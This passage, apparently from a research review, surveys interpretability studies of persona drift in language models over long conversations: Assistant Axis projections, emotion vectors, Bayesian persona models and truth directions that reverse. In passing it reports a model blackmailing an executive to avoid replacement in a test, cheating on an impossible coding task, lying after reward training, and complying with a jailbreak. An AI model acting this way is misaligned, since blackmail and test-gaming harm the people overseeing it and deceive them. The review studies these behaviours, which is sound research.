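Lu and colleagues had a second language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played this role, so that the results wouldn't depend on one simulated user's habits. For each kind of conversation, the researchers wrote five user characters, each with a short backstory and a typical way of using chatbots. Kimi K2 produced 20 topics per character, which gave 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns. The models under study were again Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this time without a system prompt. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

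At each turn, the researchers averaged the response activations over all the conversations that had lasted that long, then projected the average onto the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

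Averaging can smooth out sudden drops that happen at different turns in different conversations. The later averages can also include fewer conversations, since some ended early. If the calmer ones tended to end first, the average would fall even if no single conversation drifted. But the individual conversations that Lu and colleagues plotted declined gradually, so these effects probably don't fully explain the average's gradual decline.

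The fall is also hard to interpret as a change in any particular trait, because the axis measures distance from the default Assistant. A reply to someone in distress should differ from a reply about a software bug, so some of the gap between therapy and coding may reflect the subject or an appropriate change of tone.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users probably don't behave quite like real ones. A model told to play a troubled user may stay on topic for 15 turns, whereas a person might stop to ask for a recipe. The three target models were also not frontier models, and none reasoned step by step before answering.

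### Does the latest message decide the position?

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict from each message both the projection of the model's next response and the change in projection since its previous response.

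The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the model's position but only about 10% of the variation in the change in position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position.

They also grouped similar messages together. Requests for a bounded task, technical questions, editing and practical how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant. Four other kinds of message led to low projections:

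- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding to know what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a particular author's voice
- revealing emotional vulnerability

On one reading, each message largely resets the model's position. The low figure for the change is compatible with this reading, because the change depends just as much on the previous message, which the regression leaves out. Suppose that the model has no memory and that the latest message explains 65% of the variation in its position. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about 33% of the change. If their effects had a correlation of 0.55, because users tend to follow a message with a similar one, it would explain only about 10%.

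These results fit less well with the idea that each message moves the model a certain distance from its previous position. In that case, the message should predict the change in position well and the new position poorly.

The other interpretation is that the message predicts the position because it reflects earlier turns. One user in the experiment complained, "You're still hedging", which reveals how the model had answered before. An embedding of that sentence contains this information, so the regression can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of earlier turns. The messages also came from all four kinds of conversation, so part of the regression's accuracy may come simply from distinguishing therapy-like conversations from coding ones.

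A conversation can drift steadily even if the model has no memory of earlier turns. Suppose the model always matches the emotional intensity of the latest message, and the user raises the intensity by 10% in response to each reply. By the 15th turn, the intensity is 3.8 times what it was at the start, and the model's projection has moved with it. This drift comes from the exchange, so the model would return to normal as soon as the user made a neutral request, such as one for a spreadsheet formula.

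Something close to this happened in the conversation where Qwen played a broker of insider information. Its projection fell after the jailbreak and when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. It had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. The return took several explanations, though, and Qwen didn't refuse in the other half of the runs, so the earlier turns still had some influence.

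### Losing a persona from the system prompt

An older explanation of drift comes from a 2024 study of personas assigned by a system prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found drift within eight rounds. They attributed it to attention decay, meaning that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Attention weights at any position add up to one, so new tokens can take attention away from the prompt. A 100-token prompt makes up half of a 200-token context but only 1% of a 10,000-token one.

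Attention decay can't explain the drift in Lu and colleagues' experiment, because their models had no system prompt to attend to. The default Assistant comes from training, and the text of a conversation can apparently displace it too. If attention decay were the cause, the decline would also be similar in all conversations of the same length, but coding and therapy-like conversations led to quite different positions.

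### Models talking to each other

If drift comes from the exchange, it should depend on the conversation partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as social policy. Seven models debated copies of themselves and, in 17 pairings, each other. The researchers instructed one side to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They analyzed only text, using embeddings of each response, a judge model's ratings of conversational traits, and the models' own answers to an opinion questionnaire.

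When models debated copies of themselves, different models' responses started out similar and then diverged. Each model's responses moved toward their own region of the embedding space, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The same pattern appeared when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

Ko and Geiping's main measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the first model's own responses. They treat any score above 1 as separation, and their scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average distance between two sets includes the spread of both, so the score always exceeds 1. Two models whose final responses had the same centre and spread would score 2. The case for distinct regions therefore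 rests more on the diverging paths and the repeated runs. Twenty turns may also be too few to tell whether a conversation has settled or is still moving.

In debates between different models, the final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. Some models moved much more than others. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 10 is its partner's, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended at about 2.7 on average and GPT-4.1 nano at about 6.7, though GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners came to do so more with it than with copies of themselves. A trait that appears late in a conversation may therefore come from the partner rather than from the model's own tendencies.

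All the models also moved away from the line between the two endpoints, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 times the line's length. A projection onto that line would not measure this movement.

In the best-known case of models drifting together, recounted by Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. This would be the same feedback as with the user who raises the intensity by 10%. Models don't always escalate this way. In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, the models settled on particular opinions instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

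### Long coding sessions

Conversations of 15 or 20 turns are short compared with the sessions people now have with coding agents. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two tools in which a model edits files and runs commands. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns and averaged 214.

The researchers copied the context at several points in a session, added a personal question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the model answered, so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For example, they asked the model for its favourite programming language. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to a cautious, impersonal Assistant manner.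 The measure of drift is:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

After filler, a model would typically reply that it has no personal preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python and praise its fast feedback. This is a narrower and less worrying sense of drift than Lu and colleagues'. But the design has an advantage over their regression. It puts the same final message after different histories, so the gap would be zero if only the latest message mattered.

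Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, where a step is any message from the user or the agent. On five questions about coding, 17 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues studied, scored 0.03 higher after the session. Simple factual questions produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested, so the sessions had not just confused them.

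However, the gap didn't build up over thousands of steps. The researchers looked more closely at the first 1,500 steps for four Claude models:

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Each figure comes from 25 answers per condition and is uncertain by roughly ±0.2 to 0.5, so most of the later changes could be noise. Where there was a large change, it came within the first 25 steps.

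Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier messages with a summary, made almost no difference on average. Shuffling the session or substituting an unrelated one also made almost no difference. The models therefore seem to respond to the kind of text in their context rather than to a relationship with the user built up over hours.

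One weakness of this conclusion is that the models read a window of about 30,000 characters in the main runs, so a snapshot from late in a session gave them no more text than an earlier one. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with complete contexts and found an average change of 0.01 from start to end, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18. The test could therefore have missed a gradual change as large as Sonnet 5's average gap, which was about 0.17.

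The size of the gap also depends on which model judges it. Across five judges, Sonnet 5's average ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so it isn't certain that this model drifted at all. The differences between models are more reliable, since Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every judge. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models and found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so drift evidently isn't limited to older or smaller models.

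In one test that required no judge, the researchers asked for a single command without any introduction. The older Claude models typically wrote 1.5 to 10 times as much after a real session as after filler.

Ding and colleagues also tried a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, together with an example of a terse answer. It raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and its effect was still strong about 100 messages later. Unrelated reminders in the same format raised the score to about 2. The first reminder nearly dictates the kind of answer the judge scored highly, so its effect is weak evidence about character. But it shows that text from much earlier in a conversation can still affect a reply, which is evidence against the view that only the latest message matters.

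### Do the activations and the text agree?

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the Assistant, whereas Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen 3 32B, which had a positive gap in all 57 sessions. The questions probably matter more. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, and Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about preferences. A model could give ordinary coding help throughout and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

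Nearly all of Ding and colleagues' evidence is text, partly because companies don't give outsiders access to the activations of their leading models. The exception is a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. The researchers measured how far a stretch of a coding session had moved the model's projection on the Assistant Axis, then steered the model back by up to 1.5 times that distance. Steering restored the projection without restoring the quality of the answers. The judge's score tended to fall as the projection rose, with a change of −0.24 on the scale from 0 to 3.

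This is evidence against using the axis as a general gauge of drift, since a normal projection would have missed a change visible in the text. The evidence is limited because it comes from four steering strengths in one model, and nobody checked whether the steered text remained fluent. The researchers also steered at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. Choosing a favourite language may also have little to do with the difference between an Assistant and a ghost, in which case the axis would be the wrong direction for measuring this kind of drift.

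## Does a model hold a trait as a lasting state?

A model could stay hostile throughout a conversation in two ways. On the lasting-state hypothesis, once the model has taken on a hostile persona, it represents hostility at most tokens, even where hostility doesn't affect the next word. On the recomputation hypothesis, the model computes at each token which traits matter for the next few words, and its behavior stays consistent because it keeps processing the same earlier text. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis, which fits recomputation somewhat better. But they measured averages over whole responses, and the hypotheses differ mainly in their predictions for individual tokens.

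### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model with a hostile persona writes a 100-token answer, and ten of the tokens express hostility. If the model holds hostility as a lasting state, the projection onto the hostility vector might be 1 at all 100 tokens. If the model recomputes the trait, the projection might be 10 at those ten tokens and 0 at the other 90. The mean projection over the response is 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

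The user then asks for a list of prime numbers, and the persona gives it without comment. If the model holds the trait as a lasting state, the projection stays at 1, but if the model recomputes the trait as needed, the projection drops to 0 and rises again when the persona next has a reason to insult someone.

This difference affects what an average over long text measures. If every token carries the same signal, averaging only removes noise, as in the toy model. If the model recomputes the trait, the average also depends on how often the trait is relevant to the conversation, so a hostile persona looks harmless while it lists prime numbers. Averaging over more text would still help, because it would include more of the relevant tokens.

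Real models may fall in between. *Many Are My Names* describes two role-play features, one active mainly just before a reply and the other active throughout continuous stretches of speech.

### Where a persona could last

Information can persist in a language model without appearing in the activation at the current token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that at every token, each attention layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. The KV cache stores both. At a later token, the layer computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds to the current activation the values whose keys match best. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens.

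The cache is computed from the text, though. When a provider moves a conversation to another server, it usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript, and the result is almost identical. A persona can therefore depend entirely on the earlier text under both hypotheses. They differ on whether the model writes the persona into the activation at most tokens or retrieves it when needed.

In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin found that the projection onto the Assistant Axis at the user's tokens depended little on which persona replied. This counts against a state present at every token of a conversation, but the persona could still be present throughout its own replies. They suggest the cache as one way it could carry over from one reply to the next.

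### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed token-by-token evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, then averaged across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties.

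The researchers averaged over whole passages to estimate the direction, but the projections were uneven even within the original stories. They were highest where the text expressed the emotion or gave grounds for inferring it. A direction estimated this way evidently doesn't necessarily track something constant throughout a passage.

The researchers call the vectors "locally scoped", meaning they track the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming words. Anthropic's shorter summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of Claude writing a story, during which the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions. They may return to tracking Claude's when the story ends.

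Several experiments support this description. In one, the researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who was nervous about AI. The readings just before Claude's reply had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message, but 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens.

In another experiment, the text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each again. At a word such as "her", the activation of the vector for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to have retrieved the emotion when the text referred to that person, as the recomputation hypothesis predicts.

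Some emotional context persisted. The researchers compared two messages about a marriage, one in which things had been "really hard" and one in which they had been "really good". Both messages then continued with the same sentences about an anniversary party. During those shared sentences, the projection onto the "happy" vector still differed slightly in the later layers. The difference became large again just before Claude's reply, where it would affect what Claude wrote.

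Attention patterns give some further support to the idea of re-reading. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined 200 replies to emotional messages. While writing, the model gave only 5.8% of its attention to the user's message, but within that message, emotional words received 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. The projection onto the user's emotion was lower later in the reply. However, attention weights don't show what information the model took from the emotional words, and the projection could be lower simply because a good reply to a furious user should become less furious as it goes on.

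### Looking for a persistent emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues from descriptions of a character's emotional state and varied whether the character showed that emotion. They then trained one probe on all the dialogues to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character did | Probe accuracy |
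|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussed a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topic is closest to the list of prime numbers, because nothing in the conversation would prompt the emotion. Accuracy on the neutral topic was well above chance but much lower than in the other conditions.

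The test dialogues came from the same generation process as the training dialogues, so these results may not be evidence for a lasting state. When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotion. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The unemotional passages are weaker evidence for this than the low readings, since a working probe for unexpressed emotion might well respond to text that doesn't look emotional. The researchers conclude that if a persistent state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or holds it in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

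Steering can't show whether a model holds a trait as a lasting state, because keeping a direction at a high value can produce a lasting change in behaviour even if the model doesn't normally keep it there. In a test where an early version of Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, it did so 22% of the time without steering. The rate rose to 72% when researchers added the "desperate" vector throughout, at 5% of the length of a typical activation. In ordinary use, however, the projection onto this vector rises and falls. During an impossible coding task, it rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after a cheating solution passed the tests.

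### Are emotions comparable to traits?

Traits usually last longer than emotions, so locally scoped emotion vectors don't show that trait vectors are local too. A hostile person gets angry more easily or more often than other people, but isn't angry all the time. If a model's traits work the same way, a trait could last for an entire conversation even if its vector is inactive at most tokens.

Emotions and character traits also overlap. The list of 171 emotions includes "hostile", "greedy", "lazy", "stubborn" and "kind", all of which can describe a person's character. But the stories used for "greedy" were about a character who was feeling greedy, so the resulting vector might represent a moment of greed better than a greedy disposition. The standard procedure for trait vectors instead uses a system prompt with an instruction to show the trait throughout the response.

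Sofroniew and colleagues found something closer to a disposition when they compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. Just before the reply, the post-trained model had higher readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lower ones for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging prompts. The model's weights, which are the same at every token, could produce this tendency without any persistent activation.

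How researchers define a trait can also favour one hypothesis. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) looks for internal representations that respond to trait-relevant expressions. A signal equally strong at every token would not meet this definition.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a study of role play, gives more support to a lasting state. In its account, the model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. Drift often happens when the character's signal is too weak to overcome the model's default Assistant behaviour, and strengthening the signal made characters more consistent in long conversations. However, the model could instead be recomputing the signal from the same clues at every token. The signal could still look stable, and strengthening it should still help.

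### Context as evidence for a persona

If a model recomputes its persona from the context, we still have to explain how earlier text determines that persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose an account based on Bayes' rule. They treat a persona as a latent concept, a hidden cause that would explain the text so far. In their account, the model's "belief" in the persona is the probability it assigns to that explanation, and its answers follow from this probability.

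In Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so the logarithms add. With N earlier answers that fit the persona and steering of strength m, the equation is:

log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts by default. The constant a measures how strongly the steering vector acts, and γ measures how much evidence the examples provide. When α is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less evidence than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). Context adds evidence, while steering changes the prior by the same amount whatever the text.

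For example, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log odds without steering are −6 + √N. The last column adds steering with a × m = 2.

| Examples (N) | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

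After four examples, the persona is almost undetectable in the model's answers. It becomes more likely than not after 36, although nothing special happens at the 36th example. Steering lowers this crossover point to 16. In general, the crossover comes at:

N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that the model rarely adopts, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 earlier exchanges in which it appeared to have answered as the persona would when asked whether it would make a particular statement. They then measured the probability that it would answer "Yes" or "No" to a new statement in keeping with the persona. They fitted the equation's four constants with some steering strengths left out, and used the result to predict the model's average answers at those strengths.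 The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers, though a high correlation is easier to achieve when most of the curves rise from near 0 to near 1.

The equation describes traits that appear only after a lot of context and that the probability of a single "Yes" can then reveal. It doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because the probabilities would be the same whether the model kept a running total of the evidence in its activations or reread all the examples whenever it had to answer. An older result suggests that some of the inference happens before the answer begins. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether the model Alpaca would answer it truthfully. The probes did no better than chance when applied to the standard instruction before the question, improved as the model read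 more of the question, and did best at its end.

Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples of a persona steered more weakly than vectors computed from single questions, once all the vectors were scaled to the same length. This counts against the idea that vectors estimated from long contexts are better. The researchers call the result counter-intuitive and don't explain it. They took each activation at the last token of the prompt, so the result doesn't apply directly to vectors averaged over a long conversation.

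### Personas passed on through yes/no answers

In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier answers described the persona's attitudes. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) found that even answers to nonsense could convey a persona. They prompted a model to give either safe or dangerous advice in one area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After it had answered some questions in that area, they asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it favoured "Yes" or "No".

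They then started a new conversation that contained only nonsense questions and one-word answers. They chose the questions that best separated the two personas, and paired each question with the answer that one persona had favoured more than the other had. As a control, they used the same questions in the same order with random answers.

Radmard reports that with Mistral Small 24B, answers from the dangerous persona usually shifted the new conversation towards dangerous advice, including in other areas. Radmard measured the probability that the model gave to advice written in advance by each persona, so the results don't show how often the model would have written dangerous advice itself. Llama 3.1 8B gave less consistent results, and only the answers that followed medical advice reliably affected every area.

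The new conversation contained none of the activations from the old one, so anything the model picked up about the persona must have come from the words "Yes" and "No". A persona can therefore carry over through text alone, without a lasting internal state. But after inferring the persona, the model might have represented it at every later token.

The inference could also go wrong. In one comparison, Radmard removed the original persona prompt but left the advice in place while collecting the yes/no answers. With Mistral, the effect reversed, and answers given after dangerous advice made the next conversation safer. He suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive persona because the context contained dangerous advice it had not been instructed to give. In later layers, projections onto a vector for safe against dangerous personas broadly matched the model's behaviour, but in earlier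 layers they often indicated the opposite, so the choice of layer could have reversed the conclusion.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models infer a wider character from someone's questionnaire answers or just copy the answers. Models that copied should do better on parts of the same questionnaire than on a different one. Across nine models, the correlations between traits in the models' answers differed from those in human answers by an average of 0.293 within the same questionnaire and 0.284 across questionnaires. Copying doesn't seem to explain these results, although both errors are large for correlations.

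### Projections during reasoning

Researchers can also check whether projections stay constant within a single piece of reasoning. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, used the standard procedure to build vectors for eight "reasoning personas", such as an interpreter who restates the problem, an explorer who tries out ideas and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They then projected the activation at every token onto each vector while four open models answered multiple-choice questions.

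On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and solver active in between. These personas are stages of a task, so a pattern that looks like recomputation is expected. An interpreter, for example, should be most active when the model is reading the problem. Honesty or hostility might behave differently. The researchers also rescaled the scores to add up to one, so a rise for one persona had to lower the others.

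The projections matched the text only weakly. Another model labelled each paragraph with a persona, and the researchers checked how highly the projections ranked that persona. On a scale where 1 means the labelled persona always ranked first, the projections scored 0.35 to 0.54. A baseline that always ranked personas by how common they were scored 0.49 to 0.59, and the projections beat it in only two of the four models.

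Herrmann and colleagues also used the projections to predict whether a model's final answer would be correct. Projections onto eight random directions worked about as well. A changing projection can therefore carry useful information that has little to do with the persona the vector is named after.

Finally, the researchers steered each model towards or away from particular personas in the paragraphs where those personas had best predicted a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. Each test used only 504 questions and the researchers gave no significance estimates, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

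## Does a trait direction keep its meaning as a conversation grows?

Comparing a projection early in a conversation with one much later assumes that the direction measures the same thing both times. If the projection onto a hostility vector falls over 50 turns, the model may have become friendlier, or it may now represent hostility along a different direction. In work on factuality, researchers have found that a direction that had separated true answers from false ones ranked them in the wrong order late in some conversations. There is less evidence about character traits, but it suggests that their vectors also depend on the persona the model is playing.

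Suppose again that hostile replies average (4, 3) at the start of a conversation and friendly ones average (1, −1). They project to 4.8 and −0.2 along u = (0.6, 0.8). Fifty turns later, hostile replies average (4, −3) and friendly ones (1, 1). The averages are still 5 apart, so the two kinds of reply are as distinct as before. But they now project to 0 and 1.4 along u, so a researcher still using u would call the friendly replies more hostile.

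The problem is milder if a change of subject raises both projections by 2. The old vector would still rank the replies correctly, but any fixed threshold, such as the one in activation capping, would be 2 too low.

A falling projection doesn't show which of these things has happened. To find out, a researcher has to take examples whose correct labels are known and don't depend on the conversation, and measure them at both points. This tests construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. The test is easier to run for facts than for hostility, because a factual claim, such as that sound can't travel through a vacuum, stays true whatever the user and the model have discussed.

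### Questions with known answers

Lampinen and colleagues ran this test in January 2026, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "No" were therefore correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

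The researchers added each question to the context twice, once with each answer, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answers for 90% of the generic questions. It gives each answer a score φ, which is higher the more the activation resembles those of factual answers. To summarise a set of questions, they used a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (φ for the factual answer − φ for the non-factual answer)

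A positive margin means that the direction ranks the answers correctly overall, and a negative one means that it ranks them backwards. Here is an example with made-up scores for two questions, both of which count "No" as the factual answer:

| Question | φ for "No" and "Yes" at the start | Margin at the start | φ for "No" and "Yes" later | Margin later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | 3, −2 | 5 | 2, −2 | 4 |
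| Do you experience qualia? | 2, −1 | 3 | −3, 1 | −4 |

The margin barely changes for the sound question but reverses for the qualia question. The researchers kept generic and conversation-specific questions apart because adding the two margins would give 8 at the start and 0 later, which would hide this difference. A general shift that raises both scores for a question by the same amount leaves its margin unchanged, so it can't cause a reversal.

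### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a very short conversation. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then answers two questions wrongly. Before this conversation, the direction separated true from false answers cleanly. The separation weakened after the announcement and reversed after the two wrong answers. An ethics direction, fitted to questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

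This probably happened because the regression had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversations that is also the true answer, so the training examples didn't distinguish the two.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't separate them. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then used such a probe to read the true bit in conversations with rivals. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means it ranked the conversations in almost exactly the reverse order.

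A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. The information was therefore still there, and the first probe failed because of how it had been trained, not because the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe did have about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may simply have read a copy of the prompt.

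Lampinen and colleagues used much the same remedy. For their remaining experiments on factuality, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, so that the direction had to separate true from false answers whether or not the model was answering in reverse.

### Consciousness and chakras

They then used two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange in which Shanahan and Singler talked with a chatbot about whether it was conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed each conversation as though Gemma had produced the model's side and asked their questions at different points.

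In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject, even though the training set included opposite-day examples.

The researchers chose the layer where the regression did best on held-out generic questions, including after the conversations, so the stability of the generic questions is less impressive than it looks. But this choice can't explain the reversals, which also appeared across most of the later layers.

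Gemma's own answers changed as well. The researchers measured how often it answered each set of questions correctly:

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
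| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

(The correct answers about consciousness assume that the model has no experiences, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous.)

Because the answers and the projections changed together, the direction may have stopped representing factuality, or it may always have represented something like "what the current speaker would affirm", which matches the facts only while the speaker is a reliable Assistant. In the second case, the direction kept its meaning and the researchers mislabeled it. Either way, a lie detector built on the direction would fail, because it would classify a false claim about chakras as factual.

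### Playing a part

Several other results suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it, and got results similar to those from the replay. Gemma's activations therefore changed whether or not it had written the claims itself.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking, so the change can't be explained by the direction gradually degrading as the context grows. It fits the idea that the model recomputes its persona from the text as needed.

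Stories changed the margins much less than the conversations did. The margins hardly changed after the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. Text about a strange claim seems to have less effect than a conversation in which the model appears to make the claim itself.

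A late correction partly undid the reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its answers. In the scripted reply, the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions then rose substantially, but not enough to separate the answers correctly. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, yet Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so the margin can change without a matching change in behaviour.

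The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models may adapt more to their context, or the smallest one may just be worse at following a long conversation. Outside the Gemma family, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, with Qwen3 14B. Without earlier conversation, Qwen answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal.

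### Steering in the wrong direction

If a direction changes its meaning, steering with it could have the wrong effect. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "No" after the chakra conversation. But for the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation.

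Trait steering has often worked as intended, including in some conversations of 15 or 20 turns. The experiment with consciousness questions didn't test any character trait, but it shows why success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. A vector meant to make a model kinder could in principle make it less kind later in a conversation.

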